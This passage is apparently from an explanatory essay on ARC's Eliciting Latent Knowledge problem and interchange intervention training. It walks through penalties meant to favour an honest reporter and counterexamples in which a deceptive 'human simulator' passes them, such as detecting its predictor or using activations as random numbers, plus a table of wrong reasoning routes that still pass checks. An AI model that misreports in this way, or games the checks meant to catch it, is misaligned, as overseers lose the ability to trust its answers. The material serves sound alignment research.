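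A human simulator has to model all of human reasoning, while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. A penalty on complexity should therefore favor the translator as long as the mapping is simpler than the model of human reasoning. The mapping gets more complicated as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the rule for finding the diamond may be more complicated than a model of human reasoning.

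Penalizing computation could favor the translator, because it can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator must repeat a person's reasoning for each question. The penalty fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is fairly easy, because the simulator's computation then stays fixed as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, since a training set with hard enough questions might still favor the translator.

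The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, so one could penalise reporters for depending on later variables. But if the thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it, what people will believe is settled before the theft. A dishonest reporter could use this to answer "yes, it's still there" even earlier than an honest one could answer.

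A translator would produce nonsense with a differently organised predictor, but a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. One could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it has the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it doesn't. The check takes little computation when a short description, such as a few laws of physics, specifies the predictor.

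**Consistency.** Two plans might involve nearly the same tampering, with a visible clue in only one of the videos. If a simulator reported tampering only in that video, the inconsistency would expose it. But a more elaborate simulator could give answers that look consistent across cases, and this might still be easier than translation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

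ARC's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal that resembles the rewards for counterfactual sensitivity. It would reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching a certain video would put the chance of theft at 10 per cent. The reporter could answer "stolen" whenever the last digit of some activation is 0. Its answers would change with the predictor's state and match the person's uncertainty, but they would not depend on whether the thief took the diamond. It would still answer training questions correctly, because the video leaves no doubt in those cases.

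These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could pass, but training may not produce one. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that still works for systems much more capable than people. That is a far stricter standard than the experiments with PAPO or CIPO had to meet, and a method that fails it may work well on today's models. The researchers hadn't given up on meeting it, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

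### Naming part of a mechanism

A developer who can't write a complete causal model may still know something about how the AI should reach its answer. IIT can use this partial knowledge. Geiger and colleagues, for example, specified one relation between verb phrases and left everything else in BERT unspecified. The object boxes in *Evidence-RL* are also a partial specification. The table applies four kinds of partial specification to the question about the bridge.

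| What somebody names | Requirement | A wrong route that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence lies | The answer depends more on the sentence about the opening than on other sentences | Taking the first year in that sentence |
| Which changes matter | The answer follows a change to the opening year but not a change to the ferry's year | Taking whichever year follows the word "opened" |
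| A forbidden path | Swapping the activations for the ferry sentence leaves the answer unchanged | Taking a year from some other irrelevant sentence |
| One intermediate result | Swapping the units for the opening year between two passages swaps the answers | Recalling the year from memory and storing it in those units |

The last row shows that naming a variable doesn't determine where the model gets its value. If every passage gives the true date, a model that remembers the dates of both bridges passes all the swaps. The developer needs passages that contradict the model's memory, so naming a variable works best when combined with edits to the evidence.

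*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a form of IIT for forbidden paths. Somebody states which inputs should not affect the result. The developer then changes those inputs, keeps the relevant ones fixed, and inserts the resulting activations into a run on the original input. The loss is

task loss + λ × IIT loss

where λ sets the weight of the IIT term, which penalises any change in the result. This requires much less knowledge than a full causal model. For a medical prediction, a researcher might know that the hospital's filing code is irrelevant without knowing how the illness develops.

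As printed, however, the formula replaces all of a layer's activations. Everything after that layer then runs as it would have on the altered input, so the swap gives the same answer as editing the input. Testing a path inside the network requires swapping only part of a layer. For the bridge, the developer could change the ferry's year and copy the activations of only the opening-year units from that run into the original run. If the answer changes, the ferry's year has leaked into those units, even if another part of the network normally compensates for it.

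Forbidding a path also leaves open any path that nobody thought to forbid. In the vault example, the developers could stop the reporter from reading the predicted video, even if they don't know how the predictor represents a diamond. But a reporter that detects the thief tampering with the camera can still infer what the video will show, and from that what people will believe.
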